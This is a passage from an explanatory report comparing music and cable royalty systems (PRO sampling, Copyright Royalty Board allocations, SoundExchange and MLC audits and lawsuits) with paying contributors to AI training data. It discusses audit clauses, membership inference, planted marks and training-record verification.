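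ASCAP rejects continuous sampling of bars as too expensive for the fees involved. The PROs have the better argument on cost, but their critics have the better argument on bias. A PRO could investigate the bias for much less money by sending people to randomly chosen venues once every few years and comparing the songs they heard with the proxy data. If they recorded 1,000 performances across many venues and 30% were of songs with no credits elsewhere, the true figure would probably be within about three percentage points of that. AI developers could similarly use an attribution method that needs little compute for routine payments, and occasionally retrain models to see whom that method underpays.

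### Dividing cable royalties by estimated value

American cable royalties are closer to data attribution than PRO royalties are, because they have to be divided according to the value of the material, which nobody can observe directly. PROs can at least count performances. US law lets cable companies carry distant television stations without permission from the programmes' owners. The companies pay royalties under a formula set by law, and the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, divides the money if the owners cannot agree.

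The Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Cable Royalty Funds* covers a dispute over the royalties for 2014 to 2017 among six groups of claimants, representing sports leagues, producers of films and series, commercial stations, public television, religious broadcasters and Canadian broadcasters. Music owners and National Public Radio had already settled. The law sets the fee for a whole station, so individual types of programme have no market price, and the judges have to estimate what each would have earned in a free market.

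Claimants in these cases have used surveys that ask cable executives how they would divide a fixed programming budget. They have also used regressions, which estimate how the royalties paid by cable systems vary with the programmes they carry. Suppose systems pay $500 more on average for each extra 1,000 minutes of sport they carry, and $50 more for each extra 1,000 minutes of sitcoms. A minute of sport then appears to be worth ten times as much as a minute of sitcoms. If the systems carried 10,000 minutes of sport and 100,000 minutes of sitcoms, sport and sitcom claimants would receive equal shares.

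Rival groups point out weaknesses in each type of evidence. Executives may answer a survey differently from how they would spend money. Regressions rely on the assumption that royalties reflect choices about programmes, but large cable systems owe a minimum fee even if they carry no distant stations. A system that pays the minimum can add a station at no extra cost, so its choice reveals little about what the programmes are worth. In the dispute over the royalties for 2018 to 2021, opponents of the regressions argue that a system's willingness to pay cannot be inferred from the stations it carries, and that the volume of minutes does not equal value.

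The judges have sometimes gone wrong at the last step, when they turn conflicting estimates into percentages. In a 2015 case about religious programmes, they had rejected both sides' methods and chosen figures between the two. The appeals court for Washington, D.C. found this averaging arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, according to the legal research service Midpage. In September 2026 the same court threw out the royalty division for 2014 to 2017 and faulted how the judges had carried out the final step, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations*.

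The claimants have received partial payments, but the 2014 money still has no final division twelve years later. They could, however, examine one another's methods before independent judges who had to give written reasons, and they could appeal. A contributor with an attribution score has none of these protections. A single author could not afford such a case, although a collecting society might bring one on behalf of thousands. It would cost contributors less to adopt only the requirement to give reasons. For instance, a developer that combines several attribution methods should have to explain how it weighted them.

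### How far the comparison with AI goes

Performing rights organisations (PROs) and AI attributors both divide money among people who cannot see one another's records. They must decide how much to spend on accuracy, and they can change a recipient's income by changing a weight. PRO members have to trust that the list of songs is complete, just as AI contributors have to trust the list of scored works.

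A PRO has less reason to cheat than a developer that owes royalties on only some works, because such a developer can keep whatever it underpays contributors. A PRO divides money it has already collected, and if it underpays one member, the money goes to other members. ASCAP operates on a not-for-profit basis. BMI now operates for profit, but shifting royalties from one songwriter to another does not directly raise its income. Either PRO may still want to please famous writers, who would take valuable songs with them if they left, and several commenters suspected that the formulas favour such writers.

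Songwriters also have better evidence than contributors to AI models. Performances are public, so a songwriter who hears a band play their song can note the date and venue and claim the payment. Contributors have no comparable event to report when a model uses what it learned from their work, and, as Deng and colleagues showed, they cannot reliably hear that influence in the output.

Contributors cannot rely on the competition that the Department of Justice expected to protect songwriters, who can leave ASCAP and license future performances through another PRO. A novelist who leaves a licensing scheme can keep their books out of the next model, but the developer can go on earning money from the current model, which was trained on them.

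## What happens when a royalty audit finds underpayment?

A songwriter can check a PRO's statement against its published rules, but the amount on the statement also depends on what radio stations, streaming services and other payers reported. Checking the payers requires an audit right, a legal or contractual right to inspect their records. If an audit finds underpayment and the payer disputes it, the people owed have to negotiate, go to arbitration or sue to collect. Two American music collectives have very similar audit rights, but only one has a clear right to sue.

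### How an audit right works

Record and publishing contracts usually let an artist or songwriter send an accountant to inspect the company's books about once a year. The artist can challenge a royalty statement only until a deadline, often two or three years after the statement's date. The artist normally pays the accountant, but many contracts shift the cost to the company if the underpayment exceeds a set percentage. The accountant typically promises confidentiality and cannot examine the same period twice.

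American law gives comparable rights to two nonprofit collectives that administer compulsory licences. A compulsory licence lets a music service use any covered song or recording without asking the owner, as long as it pays a set royalty and follows the rules. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which also handles the unmatched streaming royalties, collects from streaming services for songwriters and publishers. SoundExchange collects from satellite and internet radio for performers and record companies.

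The MLC's *DSP Audits* explains the collective's powers to audit digital service providers (streaming services). For SoundExchange, the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, has the internet radio rule, and FindLaw's *Auditing payments and distributions* reproduces the part on costs.

| | The MLC | SoundExchange |
|---|---|---|
| How often it can audit a service | Once in three calendar years | Once a year |
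| Period it can examine | Up to three previous calendar years | Up to three previous calendar years |
| Who does the audit | Independent accountant with experience of music royalty audits | Accountant who does not earn a share of what the audit finds |
| Who pays | Streaming services, through a charge separate from royalties | SoundExchange, unless the shortfall is 10% or more |
| Right to sue over unpaid royalties | Stated in the statute | None, according to a 2025 ruling |

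When the MLC audits a streaming service, the service must open its books, records and data, answer reasonable requests, and make commercially reasonable efforts to obtain relevant information from third parties. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Any extra royalties go to rights holders in full. If the audit finds that the service paid too much, the MLC credits the service and takes the money back from the members who received it.

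Rights holders see the result of an audit but not the accounting records. The MLC marks any adjustment on each affected member's statement. For companies that supply background music to shops, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists who can see a payer's confidential statements, including an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Copyright owners can also audit the collective that pays them. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, an owner can do this once a year, and the outcome binds every other owner.

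The 10% rule can discourage SoundExchange from pursuing smaller shortfalls. Suppose a radio service has paid $1 million and an audit costs $60,000. If the auditor finds $50,000 missing, SoundExchange loses $10,000 even if it recovers everything. If the auditor finds $99,000, SoundExchange gains $39,000. At $100,000 the service also has to pay for the audit, so SoundExchange gains the full amount. A service that underpays by slightly less than 10% therefore risks little more than paying what it already owed, plus any late fees.

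The collectives use these rights widely. In January 2024 the MLC sent notices to 49 companies, including Spotify, Apple and Amazon, to preserve its right to audit their payments for 2021 to 2023. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Notice of Intent To Audit* (2026) lists three more, all small services, for 2022 to 2024. SoundExchange gave notice to ten licensees for the same years on 12 December 2025. They included Sirius XM, Pandora, Cox Media Group and SomaFM, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Notice of Intent To Audit* (2025). The Broadcast Law Blog, written by lawyers for broadcasters, describes such notices as annual.

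How much these audits recover is much less clear. The MLC's account of its audits gives no totals, and the large sums in the court cases below are claims or estimates, not amounts a court has ruled are owed. Even a published average would be hard to apply to payers in general, because collectives can choose to audit services they already suspect of underpaying.

### SoundExchange v. Sirius XM

Naomi Reice Buchwald (2025), the judge in the case, writes in *Memorandum and Order* that Sirius XM broadcasts more than 135 channels by satellite to about 34 million subscribers and also streams over the internet. Satellite radio and streaming have different royalty rules, and the satellite royalty depends on revenue. SoundExchange alleged that Sirius XM sold the two together and attributed too little of the price to satellite radio.

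Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for satellite radio and streaming together, and the satellite royalty is 15% of satellite revenue. If the company attributes the whole $20 to satellite radio, it owes $3.00. If it attributes $5 to streaming, the satellite royalty falls to $2.25. The company may also owe streaming royalties under separate rules, but these may not make up the $0.75 difference if subscribers stream little.

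SoundExchange hired Adeptus Partners, an accounting firm, to audit Sirius XM's payments for 2018. SoundExchange says the auditors found evidence of underpayment and that Sirius XM then refused to pay. According to Buchwald's opinion, the alleged shortfall for 2018 was about $10 million and the alleged loss from bundling was roughly $150 million. SoundExchange sued in Virginia in August 2023. Eleven months later a judge moved the case to New York, where Sirius XM argued that SoundExchange had no right to sue. The two sides tried to settle during a 45-day pause in 2025 but failed.

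On 7 August 2025, Buchwald agreed with Sirius XM and dismissed the case without considering whether the company had underpaid. Section 115 of the Copyright Act, which governs the MLC's licence, expressly lets the MLC sue for damages in federal court, but Section 114, which governs SoundExchange's, does not mention a right to sue. Buchwald concluded from this difference that Congress had chosen not to give SoundExchange that right.

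SoundExchange relied on the word "enforcement", which section 114 uses in a list of costs that the collective can deduct from royalties. Buchwald replied that the list mentions negotiations and arbitration, not lawsuits, and that Congress was unlikely to have put a power as important as the right to sue in an accounting rule. SoundExchange also pointed to its earlier lawsuits against licensees. But in those cases the parties had settled or dropped the dispute, the court had referred it to the Copyright Royalty Board, or the court had not ruled on whether SoundExchange could sue.

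The text supports Buchwald's reading, but leaves SoundExchange with weak remedies. She listed audits, arbitration and notices to copyright owners, who can bring their own infringement suits. A large record company could afford to sue, but an artist who lost $50 in 2018 could not. The U.S. Copyright Office warned in 2015 that the gap made it harder for SoundExchange to police services that broke the rules. Congress amended both sections in 2018 but did not close the gap.

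SoundExchange appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, in September 2025. It told the court that the cumulative underpayment had passed $400 million (Complete Music Update's *SoundExchange appeals ruling that says it can't file lawsuits* (2025)). That December, a California judge paused SoundExchange's suit against the speaker maker Sonos, which involves more than $3 million, to wait for the outcome of the appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Sonos Gets SoundExchange Royalty Suit Pause for Sirius XM Appeal* (2025)). Two days later, SoundExchange gave notice that it would audit Sirius XM again.

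The ruling does not change the right to audit. But Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that defends companies in royalty audits, told clients that SoundExchange might no longer be able to sue them in federal court over the results. SoundExchange has suggested that it could sue in state courts instead.

### MLC v. Spotify

The MLC has the right to sue, but it has not yet won a final judgment against Spotify. In March 2024 Spotify began reporting its Premium plans as bundles of music and audiobooks, because it had added 15 hours of audiobook listening a month. Under the federal royalty rules, a service that sells a bundle can attribute part of the price to the non-music product before it calculates what it owes songwriters. The MLC sued two months later. According to Claims Journal (2025), the MLC could not legally disclose how much Spotify's payments had fallen, but it cited a *Billboard* estimate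 of about $150 million for 2025.

The MLC argued that the audiobooks were worth nothing to subscribers because Spotify had not initially charged extra for them. Complete Music Update's *Judge throws out MLC's audiobooks bundle lawsuit* reported that Judge Analisa Torres saw the appeal of this argument and said an ordinary consumer would call the offer "a two-for-one deal". But in January 2025 she dismissed the case, ruling that Premium was a bundle because audiobooks are a distinct product with "more than token value".

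She later set that judgment aside and, in September 2025, let the MLC file a new complaint. The MLC now accepts for the time being that Premium is a bundle, but challenges the value Spotify puts on the audiobooks. Spotify based that value on the price of Audiobooks Access, a separate subscription (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Mech. Licensing Collective v. Spotify USA Inc*, 2025). The MLC argues that Audiobooks Access is itself a bundle because it also includes music with advertisements, so its price can't show what audiobooks are worth alone (Complete Music Update, 2025).

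The audiobook price has a large effect on the royalty. Suppose a bundle of music and audiobooks costs $12 a month, the music alone would also cost $12, and the rules divide the price in proportion to what each part costs alone. If the audiobooks alone cost $8, music gets 12/20 of the price, or $7.20. If they cost $3, it gets 12/15, or $9.60. The higher audiobook price cuts by a quarter the revenue on which songwriters earn royalties, although subscribers pay the same amount and hear the same songs.

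On 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal the bundle ruling before the rest of the case ends. She also struck out Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out, and held that the MLC did not have to pursue every service in the same way at the same time. The remaining dispute is whether Spotify calculated the bundle correctly, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026).

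### MLC v. Pandora

Pandora Free, an ad-supported service from Sirius XM's subsidiary Pandora, plays music chosen by an algorithm. After watching a video advertisement, a listener can choose specific songs for 30 minutes. The MLC sued in 2024, arguing that song choice, unlimited skips and replays, and personalised stations each make Pandora Free an "interactive service". Pandora would then owe mechanical royalties on every stream instead of only some of them.

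Pandora replies that the 30-minute sessions are a separate component it has already licensed, and that the rest works like radio. The MLC cites Pandora's advertising and internal guidelines, while Pandora relies on an earlier appeals court decision that a company's description of its service does not determine its legal category. Both sides made these arguments in briefs filed in February and March 2026, which asked the judge to decide without a trial (Music Business Worldwide's *The MLC and Pandora clash in opposition briefs*). The case was then before Judge Eli Richardson in Tennessee.

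After two years of litigation, Pandora also argued that the MLC has no constitutional authority to bring enforcement actions. The MLC called this argument "desperate and unfounded". If Pandora won, the MLC could lose its power to sue, which SoundExchange lacks. Creators who rely on a collective's statutory right to sue may have to defend that right as well as their royalties.

### Where AI royalties would run into the same disputes

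The parties in these three cases disagree mainly about what publicly known facts mean under the royalty rules, such as that Spotify sells audiobooks with music or that Pandora lets listeners choose songs. Accounting errors play a small part. An accountant can find missing plays, but has no special authority to decide what 15 hours of audiobooks are worth.

AI developers often sell a model inside another product, so an AI royalty contract would face the same problem. Suppose a developer sells an office subscription with an AI assistant for $30 a month, and also sells the assistant and the office software separately for $20 each. If the contract divides the subscription price in proportion to the separate prices, the assistant accounts for $15. The developer could raise the separate price of the software to $40, even if almost nobody buys it that way, and the assistant's portion would fall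 to $10. Every contributor's payout would drop by a third, although their attribution scores had not changed.

A minimum payment per user would limit the loss. A contract could also set the AI portion of each bundle's value before the bundle goes on sale, so that both sides negotiate it before either knows how much money depends on the figure.

The Sirius XM ruling would not apply directly to a voluntary AI licence such as STIM's. A service that uses SoundExchange's compulsory licence gets it from the law, and SoundExchange (2026) notes that such services are not its licensees. A collecting society that signs a contract with a developer can normally sue for breach of that contract. ASCAP and BMI are private organisations and, as Buchwald noted, can go to court for their members. A collective could still be unable to sue if a legislature created a compulsory licence for AI training without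 giving it that right. Individual songwriters could also be unable to sue under a voluntary licence, because the society signed it and they did not.

Most contributors need a collective to pay for an audit. If a contributor is owed $200 a year and the developer underpays by 10%, the contributor loses $60 over three years, which would not pay for an hour of an accountant's time. If 50,000 contributors each lose $60, the total is $3 million, and a $100,000 audit costs them $2 each. The MLC's arrangement is even better for contributors because the companies being audited pay for the audits separately from royalties.

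Even a successful claim does not guarantee payment. SoundExchange sued the internet radio company AccuRadio, but after several failed settlement conferences AccuRadio filed for bankruptcy, which halted the case. Contributors who license their work to small AI start-ups run the same risk. Quarterly payments would leave less money outstanding than annual ones.

### What an AI audit clause would have to open

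A music royalty clause that opens a company's "books and records" to auditors might not cover a neural network or the code that produces attribution scores, so an AI clause should name the records for each of the five things that contributors take on trust.

| What contributors take on trust | Records the clause should open | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted | Receipts by product, bundle prices, contracts with companies that resell the model | Money in the wrong category |
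| Works included | Training manifests for every run, including post-training | Missing works, wrong owners, added royalty-free material |
| Method and settings | Attribution code, settings, random seeds, logs of all runs | Departures from the contract, unreported runs |
| Model measured | Saved model versions and logs of which version customers used | Scores from the wrong model, falls in pay after post-training |
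| Reported arithmetic | Raw scores, the outputs scored, their prices, payment records | Errors in totals or in the payment rule |

A training manifest lists every file that went into a model. For each file, it should give a fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the owner, how often the model trained on it, and whether the developer owes royalties on it. A dishonest developer could leave files out, so the auditor should compare the manifest with the training logs. If the logs show that the model processed 10 billion word-pieces and the files in the manifest account for only 9 billion, the developer has to explain the difference.

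The logs should include attribution runs that the developer discarded, because otherwise the auditor could not tell whether the developer had picked the seed that produced the lowest royalties. Cloud computing bills would help reveal discarded runs, since the developer would have paid for those too. The MLC's right to information held by third parties is a useful model for this part of the clause, but such a right would help less when a developer uses its own computers.

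The saved versions must include the model before and after post-training, so the auditor can compare contributors' shares in both. If a share fell, the developer's records of the alternatives it tested might show why. The clause should require those records too, especially if the staff who chose between versions could see how much each would cost in royalties.

Storing this material is cheap compared with training. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Fifty saved versions would take up 800 gigabytes and cost about $16 a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents a gigabyte. The developer should keep them until any dispute ends, even if that takes more than three years. SoundExchange was still fighting over 2018 royalties at the end of 2025.

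An accountant could check the revenue and the payments but would need machine learning engineers to run the attribution code. The audit clause should let the engineers run it on the developer's computers with the original software, so that the model never leaves the company. The auditor could then report the recalculated shares and any breach without revealing the parameters, other contributors' works or customers' prompts. The parties could choose the auditor as in audits of American cable royalties, where copyright owners propose three candidates and the cable company picks one.

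The 10% threshold for shifting the cost of an audit would not work well if the auditor checked scores by retraining. In the earlier example of a contributor with a 2% share, the difference between two honest measurements had a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. A 10% shortfall is 0.2 points, so an honest developer would cross the threshold by chance in about one audit in four. A contract could instead apply the threshold to a recalculation with the original model, settings and seeds, where an honest developer's results should match the auditor's almost exactly.

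The clause should also give the developer a deadline to pay or object after the auditor reports, send technical disagreements to an independent expert, and state who can go to court if the developer still refuses. It should let the licensor end the licence for serious breaches. Under section 115, a streaming service that does not pay after a notice of default becomes liable for copyright infringement, which can cost far more than the missing royalties.

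Missing records need a separate penalty, because a developer that expects an audit to go badly could delete the logs. The contract could let the auditor estimate the missing figure and use the highest reasonable value. If the surviving evidence is consistent with a payment share between 1.6% and 2.2%, the developer would pay 2.2%.

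## How can a contributor learn whether their work was counted at all?

Most contributors won't see a training manifest because they won't take part in an audit, but they still need to know whether their work is on the list that the attributor scores. Recalculating the scores doesn't reveal a missing work, since every attribution method scores only the works on the list. Suppose a songwriter's catalogue should earn 2% of a $1 million pool, but songs worth half of that are missing from the list. The songwriter receives about $10,100 instead of $20,000, and the other $9,900 or so goes to the other people on the list.

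A payment of zero can also be correct, because a song that the developer never trained on contributed nothing. The contributor therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the work and whether the attributor scored it.

### Copies, covers and paraphrases

Attribution methods score files, and the money goes to whoever is listed as each file's owner. Suppose a poet licenses a poem that also appears on nine websites the developer scraped. If all ten files score equally and together earn $100, the poet's file earns $10. The other $90 goes to the website owners, or stays with the developer if it treats scraped pages as free. Removing duplicates before training can make this worse. If the developer keeps a website's copy and discards the licensed file, the poet's file earns nothing, and the developer's manifest will correctly show that the file was never used.

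Exact copies are easy to find, and Burnat and Davidson's clusters would group the ten files together, but someone would still have to establish that the poet owns the poem. To pay the writer of a covered song, as a PRO does, an AI attributor needs a database that links the recording to the composition, for instance through its ISWC code.

Paraphrases are harder to credit. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, call exact membership of a training set "a blurred target", because an unused text can overlap heavily with used ones, and a lightly reworded text no longer matches its original. If twenty websites rewrite a newspaper's scoop, the model may learn the story entirely from them, and they would get the credit. Copyright generally protects wording, not facts, so the newspaper may have no legal claim to those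 royalties. A licence meant to cover rewritten versions has to define what counts as one.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content of each summary. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models already on the market. The Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and impose fines since August 2026, according to Compliance Hub. The template covers the main datasets and the web domains that the developer scraped most, so a large newspaper may find its website in a summary, but a songwriter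 will not find individual songs.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires high-level summaries covering 12 categories of information for generative AI systems made available since January 2022. These summaries do not identify individual works. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March a judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP, a group that supports the law, expected a ruling by the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

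A pending US bill, the TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work file a sworn declaration with a federal court. If the paperwork was in order, the court clerk would have to issue a subpoena requiring the developer to produce copies of the works or records that identify them, according to PolicySoup's *TRAIN Act*. Senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and members of the House followed in January 2026. Both versions were still in committee in mid-2026.

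The subpoena would show whether a developer trained on a work, but not whether the developer's attributor scored it. The owner would also need some reason to suspect use before asking. Contributors with a licence can negotiate for more information. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026), two lawyers advise artists to seek contracts that require audit-ready training records.

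### Testing the model from outside

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Models usually give a higher probability to text they trained on, so the simplest test flags a passage that the model predicts unusually well. But a model can predict clichés and legal boilerplate well without training on that exact text. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's predictions of the passage with those of a reference model trained on similar data without it.

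Researchers often report a test's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public, and the best AUC was 0.68. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, but the AUC of its test stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

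An accusation requires a test that rarely flags innocent developers, and the results are much worse by that standard. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-word-piece stage in the training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by subject, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to include. Their reference model was the original run, which had the same data everywhere else, so no outsider could get a better reference. When they set the test to flag only 1% of unused documents, it caught just 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. A refined version caught 8.8%, while tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6%.

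Suppose 1,000 novelists each test one book, and a developer has used half of the books. The test flags 19 of the 500 used books (3.8%) and 5 of the 500 unused ones (1%), so about four in five flagged books were used. A negative result lowers the chance that a novelist's book was used only from 50% to about 49%. If the developer had used only two books in every thousand, more than 99% of the flags would be false.

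A text is easier to detect if the model trained on it repeatedly. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test caught 41% of the papers that the model trained on four times and 79% of those it trained on eight times, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. If a poem has been copied many times, however, the test can't show whose copy the developer used. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that such tests often flag texts that closely resemble the training data but aren't in it.

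Publishers can also combine weak evidence from many texts. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher could create the pairs by writing similar articles and holding back one article from each pair at random. But the calculation assumes a reference model almost identical to the developer's. If the reference were an earlier public version of the model, the publisher would need 87 pairs.

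Without matched texts for comparison, even a large publisher could easily mistake training on a rival's articles for training on its own. The retrained model became better at predicting scientific papers it had never trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. Their average log-likelihood per word-piece rose by 0.042, and including a paper in the training data added only a further 0.023.

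Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a very strong match falls short of proof. To estimate how often a test wrongly implicates a developer, a contributor would need to know how the same model would behave if it had not been trained on the text. Commercial developers keep their data private, and retraining a large model is far too expensive. Texts written after the model's release are a poor comparison because they differ in topic and vocabulary. Unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison, because publishing a book changes what other people write. For example, a model could learn a novel's plot and famous lines from reviews without being trained on the novel.

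### Marks planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues' solution is for authors to create the comparison themselves. A news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online. Later, a tester calculates how probable the model finds that number in its place, and ranks it against the other possible numbers. The rule for false alarms is simple:

**chance that an unused number ranks in the top *k* ≤ *k* ÷ number of possible numbers**

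The publisher picked its number at random from a billion nine-digit numbers, and only 1,000 of them can rank in any model's top 1,000, so the chance of an unused number ranking there is at most one in a million. The tester can estimate the rank from a random sample of alternatives, without a reference model or the training data.

The publisher has to be able to show that it picked the number at random and before publication, for instance by depositing it with a notary. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that technical tests are more persuasive when administrative records tie them to a known work and date.

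A low rank for the real number is weak evidence that the article went unused, because the model may have trained on the article without retaining the number, or the developer may have deleted the number when cleaning the data. Repeating one mark across many articles should leave a stronger trace, but it also makes the mark easier to find and remove. Exact copies keep the mark, so it can expose a developer that used a pirated version, but a paraphrase will normally leave out a meaningless number.

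*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes subtler marks, such as distinctive phrases and patterns in computer code. It reports an AUC of 0.892, and above 0.86 after complete paraphrasing. But these figures come from 36,000 simulated trials rather than models trained on marked text, so they are weak evidence that the marks would work on a commercial model.

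Contributors can't plant marks in works already in circulation. For these works, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it would almost never produce by chance. This works mainly for texts the model has memorised, which will not include most contributors' works.

### Records made during training

A developer can make inclusion much easier to check by keeping evidence as it trains the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced proof of training data, a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that a stated dataset produced a particular model. They built on an earlier scheme called proof of learning, in which a forger could invent a second training history that ended in the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*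 (2024) points out that the model would then appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples.

Under Choi and colleagues' procedure, the developer keeps the data, code, settings, random seeds and regular checkpoints. It must also derive the starting parameters and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one letter of one book would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily fit a false dataset to a finished model.

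The verifier recomputes the fingerprint and then looks for signs of recent training, because models briefly overfit to whatever they have just trained on. If the developer says it used a batch of books between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the tenth checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting them. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The verifier also retrains any suspicious segments, which takes additional compute.

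A developer could cheat contributors by training on a book and leaving it off the record, or by listing royalty-free books that it never used, which would dilute everyone else's share. The overfitting test is good at catching unused books, and it detected when a developer had skipped even a small fraction of a segment. It can't catch unrecorded books, because the verifier doesn't have them to test. Retraining the segment can expose hidden data, but the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment, or roughly 25 million word-pieces, which is nearly 200 novels. They acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

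Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace occasional checkpoints with a record of every training step. A program running alongside training stores short fingerprints of the model's parameters, the training software's internal state and the batch of data. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain. After recording a step, the program decides at random whether to repeat it, and repeats about 1% of steps. Someone checking the record doesn't have to repeat any training. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the system slowed training by at most 19%.

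This record is the closest thing so far to what a contributor needs, because an author can use it to check a single text. It contains a fingerprint of every sequence of consecutive word-pieces of a fixed length, and the author can fingerprint their own text in the same way and look for exact matches. If the sequences are 50 word-pieces long, changing every fortieth word-piece removes every match. The check therefore misses paraphrases and translations, and a version adapted to music would miss covers.

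Repeating 1% of steps also misses small additions. A hidden book that affects one step has a 99% chance of going undetected, while hidden data that affects 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, one step processed about 490,000 word-pieces, enough for three novels. At that size, a developer could probably hide one novel but would almost certainly be caught hiding 1,500. Liu and Sharma's tests detected nearly all meaningful amounts of undeclared text, but the text was spread evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch. Their practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's computers.

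*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that takes less computation and covers post-training, where a developer could also add works without declaring them. The trainer stores the model at the start and end of each interval of up to 2,000 steps and publishes fingerprints of these copies. A committee then retrains randomly chosen intervals and compares the gradients. This adds about 14% to the computation. Because different graphics processors give slightly different results, the committee has to accept small differences, and the effect of a few extra pages of text could fall within that tolerance. Su and colleagues do not aim to detect every deviation.

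Their system protects a customer who chooses the data and hires someone else to train the model. An AI developer usually chooses the data and trains the model itself, so contributors would need their collecting society to approve the dataset before training starts. The society should also get the list of works that the attributor scores and compare it with the training record. If a licensed song appears in the record but not on the list, the society has found an underpayment without calculating any attribution scores.

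## Can reported scores be tested without repeating the whole calculation?

Even if a collecting society has confirmed the list of works, contributors still have to trust the attribution scores. An auditor could recalculate them, but the methods that most closely match the results of retraining require training thousands or even millions of models. Karchmer and colleagues designed a test for an auditor with far less computing power than the developer. They call the developer, who makes a claim about the scores, the prover, and the auditor, who checks the claim, the verifier.

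### Scores as a forecast

The test uses the scores to predict the results of retraining. Suppose the auditor trains a model on only some contributors' data and measures its utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted utility is a baseline plus the scores of the contributors included, minus the scores of those left out.

In the earlier example with contributors A, B and C, the best possible forecast has a baseline of 0.5 and scores of 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C. For A and C together, it gives 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.60, while the true utility is 0.70. The forecast is off by 0.10 for each of the eight possible groups, including the empty one, so its average squared error is 0.01. Even the best forecast has this error because A and B hold similar material, and a forecast that only adds and subtracts scores cannot represent the overlap.

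An auditor who flips a fair coin for each contributor picks each of the eight groups with equal probability. The best scores are then half of the contributors' Banzhaf values. A contributor's Banzhaf value is the average amount they add over all groups. Banzhaf and Shapley values agree in this example but often differ, so a developer that honestly reported Shapley values could fail the test.

### Why a low error proves little

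The simplest test is to pick random groups, retrain the model on each, and compare the results with the forecast from the scores. Estimating the average squared error to within a margin ε takes on the order of 1/ε² retrainings. The auditor would accept the scores if the error was below a limit set in the contract.

Karchmer and colleagues point out that a developer could halve every score and still pass. In the example, halving raises the error from 0.01 to about 0.024, so a limit of 0.03 would accept both the honest scores and the halved ones. A stricter limit would catch the halving, but the auditor doesn't know how low the error of honest scores would be, since that depends on how much the contributors' data overlaps. An auditor who measures an error of 0.22 can't tell whether other scores would have had an error of 0.022.

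Halving every score cuts payouts only if the developer pays a fixed amount per unit of influence. If the developer divides a fixed pool, each contributor's share stays the same. A developer that wanted to pay less from a fixed pool would lower contributors' scores relative to those of royalty-free works. Suppose four contributors' works and four royalty-free works all have scores of 0.10. The contributors should receive $500,000 of a $1 million pool, but if the developer halves only their scores, they receive about $333,000.

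### Comparing the scores with the best possible ones

Karchmer and colleagues propose measuring the excess error instead, which is the error of the reported scores minus the error of the best possible scores. When the auditor picks groups by fair coin flips, the excess error has a simple formula:

**excess error = sum over all contributors of (reported score − best score)²**

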